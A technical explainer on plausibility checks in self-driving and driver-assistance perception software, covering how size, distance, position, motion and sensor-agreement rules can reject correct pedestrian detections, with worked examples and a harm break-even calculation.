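# Plausibility checks on AI perception and the risk of rejecting correct detections

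## What a plausibility check does to a detection

A plausibility check is a rule in a vehicle's software that tests whether a detected object could plausibly be there. Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance use these checks because cameras, radars and the neural networks that interpret their signals sometimes detect things that do not exist, such as a pedestrian where there is only a reflection, or a car floating above the road. The check may compare the object's size, position or movement with what is physically possible, or look for the same object in a second sensor's data. If the object fails the check, the vehicle ignores it or delays its response. This prevents needless braking for objects that do not exist, but if the detection was correct, the vehicle responds late or not at all to a real hazard.

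Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver-assistance function that, when its software calculates that a collision is imminent, warns the driver, applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, and adds force if the driver brakes too weakly. In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, that requires new light vehicles to have AEB that brakes for both vehicles and pedestrians. The general compliance date is September 2029.

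Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. It works continuously and usually brakes gently, so its designers can give it different rules from AEB's about which objects to respond to.

### One child, from sensor to brake

Suppose a child stands at the kerb between two parked cars while another car approaches at 50 km/h. The approaching car's camera records the child as a small patch of pixels. Its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, picks up some points from the child's body. Its radar may pick up a weak echo from the child among the strong ones from the parked cars. The software has not yet identified any objects in these signals.

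A neural network called the detector turns the signals into a list of detected objects. Each entry has a box around the object, a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024, *Object criticality for safer navigation*). The network produces many boxes, so engineers set a threshold and the software discards every box that scores below it. This is not strictly a plausibility check, since it tests the score and not the object itself, but it still removes a child whose box scores too low.

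The next stage is the tracker, which links detections of one object over time and works out its speed and direction. MathWorks' *trackerGNN System object* describes tracking software that starts every new track as "tentative". The software changes the track to "confirmed" once it has assigned enough detections to it, and deletes it if detections stop coming. If a detection already carries a known class, the software confirms its track at once. A child labelled "pedestrian" would therefore skip the wait that the same child would face as an unlabelled detection.

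Sensor fusion combines the results of several sensors into one list, so that a child detected by both the camera and the lidar becomes a single entry. The order of tracking and fusion varies between systems. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) describes a network of roadside sensors in which each sensor keeps its own tracks. A central module groups the tracks that seem to belong to one object and merges each group. Only confirmed tracks are grouped, so one sensor's track of a child adds nothing to the merged list while it is still tentative. In the open-source driving system Autoware, up to twelve detection channels feed one shared tracker, which performs the fusion, according to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*.

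The software then predicts the child's path and compares it with the car's. If the paths cross soon enough, it requests braking.

Checks can sit at almost any point along this route. Carmakers publish little about theirs, but Autoware's documentation is open. Its detectors have score thresholds (0.35 for the standard lidar detector, 0.2 for one of the camera detectors). After the lidar detector, an optional validator removes any box with no lidar obstacle points inside it. Another filter compares objects with the map. The tracker's settings, listed in Autoware's *multi object tracker*, determine whether each channel may start a new track and whether the tracker should rely on that channel's existence probability, size and class.

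Autoware also sends the planning software the lidar points that remain after ground removal, separately from the list of objects. If a filter deletes a child from that list, the planner may therefore still receive the child's lidar points as a cluster of obstacle points. This gives some protection, but less than a listed object would, because the points have no label or predicted path.

### What can happen to a detection that fails

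The most drastic thing a plausibility check can do to a detection is delete it. The stated purpose of Autoware's *detected_object_validation* package is to eliminate "obvious false positives", and its filters do so by removing objects from the list. A user's bug report, Autoware's *obstacle pointcloud based validator node Incorrectly removes the small DetectedObjects (traffic cone)*, describes correct detections being removed this way. The detector occasionally found small objects such as traffic cones, but the validator, which counts lidar points, then removed them. This is one report about an older version, with no count of how often it happened. Small objects return few lidar points, so the same check may be more likely to remove a child than an adult.

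Whether the map filter removes an object can depend on the object's label. Autoware's *object_lanelet_filter* removes objects outside the mapped lanes, where a child on the pavement may well be standing. In the validation package's default settings, however, the filter applies to objects labelled "unknown" and not to pedestrians. It may therefore remove the child if the detector has not recognised the child as a pedestrian.

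Autoware.Auto's *off_map_obstacles_filter_nodes*, the design note for a related filter, explains why the filter deletes obstacles that are off the map. Such obstacles, many of them spurious, kept interrupting the car while it parked. The note calls the filter a "temporary workaround" and says the true solution would be better detections and a parking planner that could resume after an interruption. The filter made up for weaknesses elsewhere in the system, but it would also have deleted a real obstacle that was off the map.

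A gentler design keeps the object but lowers the confidence that it exists. Geissler and colleagues split the belief about each object into three parts: exists, does not exist, and unknown. If a sensor reports an object outside its own field of view, weight moves to "unknown", because the sensor is unreliable there. Other failed checks move weight to "does not exist". A second sensor with a good view can still restore the object. But a later step has to decide whether to keep the object, and if the belief that it exists ends up below that step's threshold, a correctly detected child is still dropped.

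A check can also change an object's class, for instance from "pedestrian" to "unknown", or a setting can make the tracker ignore the class that a channel supplies. The object stays, but the change can cause problems later because other rules, such as the map filter, treat unknown objects more strictly.

A plausibility check can also delay the response to a detection, because many systems require the detection to recur over several frames or appear in a second sensor before the vehicle acts. According to its documentation, Autoware's *multi object tracker* needs three measurements by default before it treats a pedestrian track as confident, and by default it does not publish tentative objects. If the detector delivers ten results a second, the third arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time. This delay is small when every frame yields a detection,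 but it doubles if the pedestrian is detected only in every second frame, and if the gaps grow long enough, the tracker may delete the track and begin again. The lidar maker Blickfeld lets users adjust this trade-off with a single sensitivity setting. At high sensitivity, tracking starts while it is still quite uncertain whether the object exists, and at low sensitivity it starts only after clear detection in several consecutive frames.

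In the remaining outcomes, the software limits its response. It may accept the evidence for the child as enough for a warning but not for braking. A forward collision warning, as NHTSA defines it, alerts the driver and does not brake the vehicle, so a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken stop, and designers can require less evidence for it. Or the software may block any response in certain conditions, even though the object is on the list and undisputed. Ford's speed limit on responding to stopped vehicles is one such rule.

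### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive, or ghost detection, is a detection of something that is not there or is not an obstacle. A false rejection happens when a check discards a correct detection.

Plausibility checks address a real safety problem. In *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022) warn that failing to detect a pedestrian crossing the street can immediately create an unsafe situation. Ghost detections cause sudden jerks and can lead to rear-end collisions, because the driver behind has no reason to expect the car in front to brake. NHTSA also warns that false activations may produce hard braking where none is warranted, "potentially causing rear-end crashes", and that a vehicle with excessive false activations may count as having a safety defect.

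The checker that Vivekanandan and colleagues built also shows how removing false positives can cause missed detections. It tests boxes from a camera-based car detector against lidar points, the level of the ground and the outlines that a second neural network draws in the image. If the second network has drawn no matching outline, the checker counts the box as a false positive. That is reasonable as long as the second network rarely misses a car, but whenever it misses one that the detector found, the checker rejects a correct detection.

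Ceccarelli and Montecchi describe a case from recorded driving data in which their detector produced a box for a real bus, but the software discarded it because its score was below the threshold of 0.55. They then tried a rule that kept every box whose position and motion made it potentially dangerous, whatever its score. This restored the bus, with a slightly wrong size and orientation, and moved the planned path closer to the one a perfect detector would have produced. Over the whole sample, however, the rule did not help. It also restored boxes for many objects that did not exist, and with the strictest version the average gap between the planned and ideal paths grew slightly, from 79.0 to 81.4 on their measure. That measure captures how far a path departs from the ideal but not how dangerous the departure is, so the result does not settle which rule is safer.

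Both errors are harder to count than their definitions suggest. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices that decide whether a test scores a detection as true or false, including the labelling policy, the treatment of partly hidden objects and the area that counts as relevant to safety. For example, if the people who label a test recording leave out anyone mostly hidden by a parked car, and a detector finds a child there, the test counts the detection as a false positive. A plausibility check that rejects this detection then appears to have worked correctly.

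A plausibility check can also reject correct detections if it reuses limits that engineers wrote for another purpose. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, suggests restricting a pedestrian detector to conditions in which it performs well enough, for example where less than half of the person is hidden. This is a sensible limit on when to rely on the detector. But a check that used the same limit as a reason to reject detections would discard a correct detection of a child more than half hidden behind the bonnet of a parked car.

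The vocabulary can mislead too, since a check can raise false alarms of its own. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) reports a false alarm rate below 5 in 1,000 for its plausibility checks in a pedestrian scenario, with artificial noise added to the true positions. Work on monitoring often calls such alarms "false positives", but they concern real objects, so if a vehicle dropped an object at each alarm, every one would be a false rejection.

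### Missed, rejected or suppressed

If the car hits the child without braking, at least three different things may have happened in the software, and a bystander could not tell them apart. The detector may never have produced a box for the child. It may have produced one that a check rejected. Or the software may have kept the detection while a rule delayed or blocked the braking, as happened in the Tempe crash of 2018. A detection that the tracker still marks as tentative belongs in this last group, because the software has kept it but not yet acted on it.

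Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. If the detector missed a child, the remedy is a better detector or better sensors, and loosening the checks would change nothing. If a check rejected a correct detection of the child, the detector was good enough and the check was at fault. If a later rule suppressed the response, improving the detector or the earlier checks may be wasted effort.

Only the vehicle's internal logs can separate these cases reliably:

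| Failure | Detector output before any filter | Object and track lists after the checks | Braking function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | No box for the child | No child | No reason to brake |
| Rejected | Box present | Child absent | No reason to brake |
| Suppressed | Box present | Child present, perhaps as tentative | Braking blocked, delayed or reduced to a warning |

The detector's log has to include the boxes that scored below the threshold. Without them, the bus in Ceccarelli and Montecchi's example would look like an object the detector never found. Each check should also record which objects it removed and why, and all the records need a common clock, since a difference of a few tenths of a second may decide whether a response was late. The raw images and lidar points also help, because they show whether there was anything for the detector to find. Even with all these records, a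 single case can include both misses and rejections. The traffic cones in the Autoware report seem to have been missed in most frames and rejected in others.

Manufacturers have no general duty to make production cars keep such records. While preparing its AEB rule, NHTSA asked whether manufacturers should have to store data about significant AEB activations. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States, supported this, warning that without the data it would be extremely hard to determine whether and how far these systems were engaged during a crash. The supplier ZF thought it might help to know how the system had classified the object that triggered the braking. Another supplier, Bosch, objected that a recorder cannot establish whether a decision was reasonable given the sensor data. Volkswagen said that judging an activation would in most cases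 require camera data, which most current vehicles cannot store. NHTSA left the requirement out, noting that when it opens an investigation it can demand whatever data manufacturers already collect.

The proposal would have helped more with false positives than with rejected pedestrians. NHTSA's example of an event that would trigger a recording was an AEB activation that cuts the car's speed by more than 20 km/h. That would capture hard braking for an object that isn't there, but not a case where the car discards a correct detection of a child and drives on.

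## How the rules are built: size, distance, position, motion and agreement between sensors

A plausibility check usually contains a number that an engineer had to choose, such as a maximum height or a minimum count of laser points. Some of these numbers are in Autoware's default settings and in research papers, and owner's manuals contain a few hints about them.

### Size

A camera measures objects in pixels, so the software has to convert pixels into metres before it can judge whether a pedestrian has a credible height. An object twice as far away looks half as tall, which gives:

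> object height = box height in pixels × distance ÷ focal length

The focal length, also in pixels, measures how strongly the lens magnifies. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 42.5 pixels tall at a distance of 40 metres contains an object 1.7 metres tall, which is a plausible height for an adult. At 100 metres, the same box would contain an object 4.25 metres tall. A "pedestrian" of that height is probably a figure on a billboard, and a size limit removes it.

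*3D Bounding Box Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles by Cascaded Geometric Constraints* (Fang, Zhou and Liu, 2019) uses this relation in a single-camera car detector, then discards boxes whose dimensions are wrong for a car. Cars suit this test because they vary little in size. The average car in the paper is 1.52 metres high, 1.64 metres wide and 3.86 metres long. The filter also compares objects with each other. Of two cars of similar height, the farther one should look smaller, and a box counts as false if its overlapping neighbours on both sides lie at very different depths from it. The neighbour rule catches boxes with badly wrong distances, but it would also match a real car pulling out in front of two distant ones. The paper's accuracy figures come from runs without the filter, so they don't show how many correct boxes it removes.

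People vary in size more than cars do. *Annotation driven MAP Search Space Estimation for Sliding-Window based Person Detection* (Becker, Hübner and Arens) uses a mean height of 171.5 cm and a standard deviation of 12 cm, taken from German population statistics. Limits covering the middle 95 per cent of that distribution would run from about 1.48 to 1.95 metres. A person one metre tall, the height of a small child, would be six standard deviations below the mean, or roughly one person in a billion. The distribution describes adults, so a size rule built on it would reject small children even if the camera measured them accurately.

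Several owner's manuals give height limits for detecting pedestrians. Toyota's *PCS (Pre-Collision System)*, an online manual page that names no model or year, lists pedestrians shorter than about 1 metre or taller than about 2 metres among those the system may not detect. Honda gives the same figures in an American online manual, also without a model or year, and so does Lexus for the LC 500. The wording goes back at least to the 2015 Acura TLX manual, in a page on ManualsLib titled *Forward Collision Warning (FCW) with Pedestrian Detection*. Kia's 2021 K5 manual lists "short" pedestrians without giving a height.

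Readers cannot infer the code from a stated limit. The system may discard any pedestrian box under a metre, the detector may have been trained on too few pictures of small children, or the manufacturer may never have tested with anything shorter and written the warning to be safe. The other conditions in the manuals are just as ambiguous. Honda, for example, lists pedestrians with raised hands. An adult of 1.7 metres with both arms up makes a box more than 2 metres tall, so the warning could come from a height limit or from a lack of training images showing that posture.

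### Distance, and half a degree of pitch

The size formula needs a distance. Lidar and radar measure it directly. A single camera has to infer it, and a common way is to look at where the feet meet the road. If the road is flat and the camera is level at a known height, the feet of a nearby person appear far below the horizon and those of a distant person just under it:

> distance = focal length × camera height ÷ pixels between the horizon and the feet

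For example, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is mounted 1.5 metres above the road, and an adult 1.7 metres tall stands 40 metres ahead. The feet appear 37.5 pixels below the horizon, and the detection box around the person is 42.5 pixels tall. The software calculates a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 37.5 = 40 metres and a height of 1.7 metres, both correct.

If the nose of the car dips by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, everything in the image moves up by about 9 pixels. The feet are now only 28.8 pixels below the software's assumed horizon, so it calculates that the adult is 52 metres away. At that distance, a box 42.5 pixels tall means a person 2.2 metres tall, so a check with a 2.0 metre maximum rejects an ordinary adult. If the nose rises by half a degree instead, the adult's calculated height falls to 1.4 metres. The table adds a child of 0.95 metres, about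 the height of a three-year-old, and a minimum height of 1.0 metre.

| Camera pitch | Estimated distance (true: 40 m) | Adult, 1.7 m | Child, 0.95 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the software assumes | 40 m | 1.70 m, accepted | 0.95 m, rejected |
| Half a degree nose-down | 52 m | 2.22 m, rejected | 1.24 m, accepted |
| Half a degree nose-up | 32 m | 1.38 m, accepted | 0.77 m, rejected |

The child passes the size check only if the height measurement is wrong. A taller child, at 1.2 metres, also fails if the vehicle's nose is tilted up by half a degree, because the measured height is then 0.97 metres.

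The error grows with distance. Combining the two formulas gives:

> estimated height = true height ÷ (1 − pitch error × distance ÷ camera height)

The pitch error is in radians and is positive when the nose is down. At 40 metres, an error of a third of a degree is enough to push the adult's estimated height over 2.0 metres. At 20 metres, half a degree gives an estimate of only 1.92 metres, which passes. So if the error stays at half a degree as the car approaches, the check rejects the adult until the car is about 26 metres away and then accepts the same person. At 50 km/h, the car takes about a second to get from 40 to 26 metres.

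Half a degree is a small tilt. Braking pushes the nose down, and luggage in the boot lifts it. A road that starts to climb ahead of the car at a gradient of less than 1 per cent has the same effect as the nose-down error. Honda lists a vehicle tilted by a heavy load in the rear, and a modified suspension, among the conditions in which the camera may not detect pedestrians correctly. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist*, from a 2026 manual, states that the system may not detect pedestrians while the car drives uphill or downhill. Both warnings would be expected if the software assumes a flat road and a level car, though Kia mentions only that slopes affect sensor performance.

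Becker and colleagues measured how far real recordings depart from the flat-road ideal. They fitted a line relating the height of each pedestrian's box to the position of the feet in the image, using two large sets of labelled driving recordings. The feet scattered around that line with a standard deviation of 13 pixels in one set and 15 in the other. Both figures are larger than the 9 pixels in the example, although pixels from different cameras are not strictly comparable. Differences in people's height and careless labelling add to the scatter, but Becker and colleagues attribute more of it to changes in the ground geometry as pedestrians get farther away.

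The detector searches only a corridor wide enough to contain a chosen share of the labelled pedestrians, so the corridor's width depends on how scattered they are. At 95 per cent, this reduced false positives and left the miss rate unchanged, but narrower corridors lost the advantage. Because the detector doesn't search outside the corridor, a person there never gets a box. In a vehicle's logs this would look like a miss, although a plausibility rule caused it.

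Hidden feet cause a different error. If a parked car hides the lowest 0.8 metres of the adult at 40 metres, the box ends at the edge of the bonnet, and the software treats that edge as the feet. It then estimates a distance of 86 metres and a height of 1.93 metres. The detection passes the size check because that height is plausible, but the software now places a person who may be about to step out at more than twice the true distance.

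Measuring the distance directly avoids most of this problem. If lidar puts the adult at 40 metres, the size formula gives 1.7 metres whatever the pitch. But designers also accept a sensor's detections only within certain ranges. Autoware's *Radar faraway dynamic objects detection with radar objects* describes a design that keeps pedestrians and vehicles found by radar alone only if they are between 80 and 1,000 metres away, partly because some radars produce ghosts at close range. That design therefore relies entirely on lidar and cameras to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres.

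### Position

Cars and pedestrians rest on the ground, so a box that floats above the road is suspect. Fang and colleagues treat this as their most reliable test. Their cameras were mounted on a car 1.65 metres above the road, so the bottoms of other cars should be roughly that far below the cameras. About 1 per cent of the detector's car boxes were obviously wrong by this test alone. The rule relies on level ground, so a real car on a ramp or beyond the crest of a hill may also appear too high or too low.

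Autoware can make the same test against its map. It keeps radar objects that are between 0 and 5 metres above the mapped lane surface. A lower limit of zero leaves no room for map error, so if the map puts the road slightly too high, the filter could reject a real object as below ground. The upper limit is meant to exclude bridges and overhead railways, but many radars can't measure height, and according to Autoware, an elevated railway can stay in the output as an obstacle.

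The map also supplies sideways limits. By default, Autoware's lane filter adds no margin to the edges of the lanes, and an optional position filter keeps only objects up to 100 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side. These filters remove hedges, walls and reflections beside the road, but with their default settings they do not remove objects labelled as pedestrians. Autoware also groups lidar points into clusters as a backup for objects that its neural detector detects poorly, and by default it keeps only the clusters on the lanes. If the neural detector misses a child on the pavement, the backup may detect the child but discard the detection until the child steps into the road.

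Another position rule compares lidar points with a stored lidar map of the surroundings. Before clustering, Autoware deletes the points that match the map, which removes walls and buildings that were there when the map was made. The points from a person leaning against a mapped wall lie very close to the wall's points, so Autoware could delete them too. This can also affect a later check, because the validator that counts lidar points inside a box may receive its points after this deletion.

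Filters that rely on a map also need the car's position. If the position is missing, the older filter described in Autoware.Auto's *off map obstacles filter nodes package design* lets every obstacle through, even though the car may then brake for spurious ones. If the filter discarded every obstacle instead, a fault in the positioning software would remove real ones.

Rules about crossings are less certain than rules about size or position. No pedestrian is 4 metres tall and no car can hover, but pedestrians do appear away from crossings, only less often. Requiring more evidence for pedestrians away from a crossing may remove some false detections, but it also makes the vehicle slower to accept real people crossing there. Uber's 2018 test software went further and did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

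### Motion

Radar measures speed towards or away from itself very well, using the change in frequency of the echo, but it measures sideways speed poorly. Radar reports of objects crossing the road at high speed are therefore often wrong, and Autoware treats any radar track with a sideways speed above 7.0 m/s (25 km/h) as noise. This rule would also reject a correct track of a car crossing a junction ahead at 30 km/h.

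Stationary radar objects cause the opposite problem, because the road surface and roadside metal also return echoes. The same pipeline therefore drops vehicles and pedestrians slower than 5.5 m/s, or about 20 km/h. The limit is the same for pedestrians as for trucks, though hardly anyone on foot reaches that speed. Together, the two rules keep an object moving straight across the road only if its speed is between 5.5 and 7.0 m/s. Autoware acknowledges that with stronger filtering, "things that you originally wanted to detect will disappear", while with weaker filtering the car may be unable to start because noise constantly appears in front of it.

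Some designs check whether an object has ever moved, because a manhole cover has always been stationary, whereas a stopped car was probably moving when the sensors first detected it. This rule removes a lot of roadside clutter, but it also removes a pedestrian waiting at the kerb or a broken-down car that was already stationary when it came into range. Ford's speed limit on responding to stopped vehicles is a cruder version of this rule.

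The manuals also contain motion conditions. Toyota says its system detects objects "based on their size, shape, and movement" and warns that it may miss a pedestrian moving at high speed. Honda gives similar warnings about pedestrians who are running or crossing too quickly, and about stopped bicycles. Neither company specifies how fast the pedestrian must be moving.

Carmakers give exact limits for the speed of the car. In the 2025 GV70, according to Genesis' *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist operation*, the collision warning works for vehicles between about 10 and 200 km/h but for pedestrians only up to 85 km/h. Toyota's automatic braking covers pedestrians from 5 to 80 km/h and vehicles ahead from 5 to 180 km/h. Its separate function for pedestrians at junctions works only below about 30 km/h and only while the indicator is flashing, so it does not respond if the driver turns without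 indicating, even when the camera detects the pedestrian clearly. These limits suppress the response without checking whether the object is real.

A tracker uses an object's recent path to predict where it should be in the next frame, then draws a region, called a gate, around that point. A new detection joins the track only if it falls inside the gate. The gate may have a fixed size, or it may widen when the prediction is uncertain. Gates that widen commonly use the Mahalanobis distance, which in one dimension is the gap between the predicted and observed positions divided by the standard deviation of the prediction. A gap of 1 metre is therefore suspicious if the prediction is normally accurate to within 20 centimetres, but unremarkable if it is normally accurate only to within 1 metre.

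Autoware uses both kinds, along with limits on the area an object covers on the ground. For what appears to be the pedestrian class, the defaults are 2.0 metres from the predicted position and an area between 0.1 and 2.0 square metres. These gates stop the tracker from joining two different people into one track. Suppose a child stands still, then runs at 4 m/s while a passing cyclist hides the child from the detector for 0.6 seconds. The child moves 2.4 metres in that time, so the next detection falls outside the gate. The tracker treats it as a new object, and the wait for confirmation starts again. If the detector puts one box around several people walking close together, the box can exceed the area limit.

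Autoware's tracker also applies the rule that two solid objects can't occupy the same space. If two tracks with known labels overlap by more than a small amount, it removes the newer track. Usually this deletes a duplicate, but a child holding an adult's hand could produce the same overlap if their bounding boxes are slightly too large.

### Agreement

Confirmation over several frames works because ghosts often last only a frame or two. A common form of the rule accepts an object once the detector has found it in at least M of the last N frames. If the detector finds the object in each frame with probability *p*, and the frames are independent, the chance of passing is:

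> P(pass) = sum over k from M to N of [N! ÷ (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

If a rule requires detection in three out of five frames, a pedestrian whom the detector finds 90 per cent of the time passes with a probability of 99 per cent. A random ghost that appears in 5 per cent of frames passes about once in 860 tries. The rule therefore filters out random ghosts very well and adds only a small delay. But a half-hidden child whom the detector finds in only 30 per cent of frames passes with a probability of 16 per cent. These figures also assume that frames are independent, which makes the rule look better than it is at both rejecting ghosts and passing real objects. A reflection from a guard rail tends to recur across frames, and whatever hides a child in one frame usually hides the child in the next.

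Requiring a second sensor to agree can also reject correct detections. If the camera finds a pedestrian 90 per cent of the time and the lidar 80 per cent, and their failures are unrelated, both find the person only 72 per cent of the time. In practice their failures are partly related, because conditions such as heavy rain degrade both sensors. The combined rate may therefore be higher than 72 per cent, but it cannot exceed the lidar's 80 per cent.

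A looser form of agreement requires the second sensor only to detect something solid, not to recognise the object. Autoware's *obstacle pointcloud based validator* does this by counting the lidar points inside each detected object's box. By default it requires at least ten, whatever the object's class. A setting can require more points for nearby objects and fewer for distant ones, but the defaults set both the lower and upper bounds to ten, so a truck at 10 metres and a child at 40 metres apparently need the same number of points.

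At 40 metres, a lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically produces points 14 centimetres apart horizontally and 28 centimetres apart vertically. An adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about 22 points at that distance and passes a ten-point minimum. A child 0.95 metres tall and 0.3 metres wide returns about 7 and fails until the car is within roughly 34 metres. A fixed minimum therefore also acts as an unwritten size limit. The traffic cones that disappeared in the Autoware bug report fit this pattern.

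Autoware's *occupancy grid based validator* checks whether the ground under a detected object's box is empty. It divides the surroundings into cells, marks each as free or not free, and by default deletes an object if more than 40 per cent of its footprint is free. Cells that the lidar can't see into don't count as free, so the check doesn't penalise objects for being partly hidden. However, a small position error can lead it to delete a real object, especially a small one. If the detector places a pedestrian's box, 0.6 metres deep, 0.3 metres too close to the car, half the footprint lies on empty road and the check deletes the pedestrian. The same error puts only 7 per cent of the footprint of a detected car 4.5 metres long on empty road.

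*TruPercept* (Hurl, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that lets cars share detections, so it has to guard against a faulty or malicious car that reports objects which don't exist. If the receiving car has no lidar points inside a reported box, it may have no view of the place, in which case the system gives that car's assessment no weight. But if the laser passed through the place and hit something behind it, that is good evidence that nothing is there. To tell the two cases apart, the system checks a narrow window around the object's centre and accepts the object if more than 10 per cent of the points in that window are nearer than the centre. A pedestrian hidden behind a truck passes, because the points on the truck are nearer.

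This check is better than a plain count of points, but it needs an accurate box. The window extends a quarter of the object's width or length, whichever is smaller, in each direction. For a pedestrian half a metre across, the window is a 25-centimetre square. With the lidar spacing assumed above, only one or two points fall inside it at 40 metres. If the box is 40 centimetres too far to one side, those beams pass beside the pedestrian and hit whatever is behind, and the check treats them as proof that the space is empty.

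### Scoring the fit instead of applying separate limits

If five independent rules with hard limits each discard 2 per cent of correct detections, together they discard almost 10 per cent. Hard limits also treat small and large violations the same. If the limit is 2 metres, a pedestrian estimated at 2.01 metres fails just as one estimated at 5 metres does. The checker that Vivekanandan and colleagues built for car detections replaces some of these limits with scores called energies. An energy is zero when a box fits an expectation perfectly and grows as the fit gets worse.

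There are four. The height energy is the square of the gap between the bottom of the box and the estimated ground:

> E_height = (height of box centre − half the box height − ground height)²

A car that appears to float 10 centimetres above the road, perhaps because the ground estimate is poor, scores only 0.01. At half a metre the score is 0.25. The rotation energy does the same for tilt, since a car should stand on all its wheels:

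> E_rotation = (1 − cos θ)²

Here θ is the angle between the box's vertical axis and a line perpendicular to the road. The penalty for small tilts is close to zero, about 0.0002 at 10 degrees.

The third energy measures how well the lidar points inside the box fit the surface of a car. The checker starts from an average car shape, derived from a library of computer models, and can stretch or reshape it within limits. It then averages the squared distance from each lidar point to that surface. Beyond a certain distance the penalty grows more slowly, so one stray point does not ruin the score. For the fourth energy, the checker projects the fitted car shape into the camera image and tests, pixel by pixel, whether it covers the area that a separate neural network has marked as a car.

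The checker combines them in a weighted sum:

> E = a × E_outline + b × E_lidar + c × E_height + d × E_rotation

The check adjusts twelve numbers to find the position, orientation and shape near the detector's box that make the sum as small as possible. This matters for correct detections because detectors often place a box slightly wrong. In one example, the projected outline barely touched the real car and scored 0.6, and the score fell as the search moved the shape into place. The lidar window in TruPercept doesn't adjust for misplaced boxes.

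The search runs twice with different weights. The first run uses 0.5 for the outline, 10 for the lidar fit and 5 each for height and rotation, so it mostly finds the car shape that best matches the laser points. The second run puts more weight on the shape standing properly on the road. If the object is a car, the second run changes little, because the best fit already stands on the ground. If it is a truck that the detector has labelled a car, forcing the car shape onto the road makes the lidar fit worse, and the rise in energy indicates that the label is wrong. The truck is still a real obstacle, however, and a vehicle that deleted the box on this evidence would lose track of it unless another detection covered it.

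The method still contains hard limits. It checks only boxes within 30 metres to the front and rear and 15 metres to the sides, and it removes boxes with implausible shapes or too few lidar points before fitting starts. A height or rotation energy above 0.5 also ends the process early. The height limit is generous, since a car would have to float about 70 centimetres above the road to reach it. Even so, the checker rejected some real cars when motion or sensor noise distorted their lidar points. It is also slow, taking 680 milliseconds to check one object on an ordinary processor without parallel computing, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel more than 9 metres.

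Pedestrians would be harder to check this way. A car is rigid and touches the ground at four known places, but a person's shape changes when they walk, crouch, push a pram or carry an umbrella. A model flexible enough to fit all of these shapes would also fit more things that are not people.

The checker accepts a box if its energy score is at most 0.5. Vivekanandan and colleagues chose this threshold on an artificial test set, in which they shifted some boxes out of place and lifted others off the ground so that true and false detections were equally common. The threshold rejected most of the false ones. True and false detections are unlikely to be equally common on a real road, and if false ones are much rarer, a threshold chosen this way may reject more real cars than necessary.

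## Calculating when a rule does more harm than good

Whether a plausibility check is worth having depends on how many ghosts and real objects a car detects, how many of each the check removes, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Carmakers publish little of this data, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that over a million kilometres, a car's detector produces 1,000 ghosts that would each cause needless braking, and correctly detects 2 real pedestrians in the car's path. A rule removes 99 per cent of the ghosts and 1 per cent of the correct detections. It therefore prevents 990 needless brakings and misses 0.02 pedestrians, or one every 50 million kilometres. Dividing 990 by 0.02 gives 49,500, so the rule is worth having only if missing a pedestrian is less than 49,500 times as harmful as braking needlessly. In general:

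> break-even harm ratio = (ghosts × share of ghosts removed) ÷ (pedestrians × false rejection rate)

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Needless brakings prevented | Pedestrians missed | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 0.02 | 49,500 |
| Rule removes 90% of ghosts | 900 | 0.02 | 45,000 |
| False rejection rate of 5% | 990 | 0.1 | 9,900 |
| False rejection rate of 0.1% | 990 | 0.002 | 495,000 |
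| 100 ghosts instead of 1,000 | 99 | 0.02 | 4,950 |
| 20 pedestrians instead of 2 | 990 | 0.2 | 4,950 |

Removing 90 per cent of ghosts instead of 99 hardly changes the result, but the other inputs can change it a lot. If engineers improve the detector so that it produces a tenth as many ghosts but keep the old rule, the break-even ratio also falls to a tenth of its previous value. The same rule may be useful on motorways but harmful in a city centre, where far more pedestrians step into the road.

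### How much worse is missing a pedestrian?

According to NHTSA, a pedestrian struck at no more than 5 mph has a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury, a 4 per cent chance of a moderate one and a 1 per cent chance of a serious injury or worse. For a rear-end collision at a speed difference of 10 mph, NHTSA puts the chances at 21.9 per cent for a minor injury, 0.9 per cent for a moderate one, 0.7 per cent for a serious one and 0.1 per cent for a death, but warns that its data on low-speed rear-end collisions are imprecise.

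These figures describe collisions, but most needless brakings don't cause one, and the driver may brake for a pedestrian the system misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one needless braking in 500 causes a rear-end collision, and that such a collision is a fiftieth as harmful as hitting a pedestrian. A needless braking is then 1/25,000 as harmful as hitting a pedestrian. If the driver brakes for nine out of ten pedestrians that the system misses, a miss is 2,500 times as harmful as a needless braking, and the rule clearly does more good than harm. In a driverless car, with nobody to brake, a miss is 25,000 times as harmful. The rule still does more good than harm there, but with a false rejection rate of 5 per cent it would do so only in the car with a driver. If only one needless braking in 5,000 causes a collision, a miss in the driverless car is 250,000 times as harmful as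 a needless braking, and the rule does more harm than good there even at its original false rejection rate.

A single harm figure for each kind of mistake is a simplification. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores individual errors in recorded driving by how hard a car would have to brake or steer. In one scene, a detector missed a vehicle ahead for 38 frames. Braking to avoid it would have required 10 m/s², the maximum on the scale, but a gentle lane change would have been enough. A ghost in the same scene would have caused only mild braking, at 1.46 m/s², but it lasted 24 frames, which added up to a speed loss of 17.5 m/s (63 km/h).

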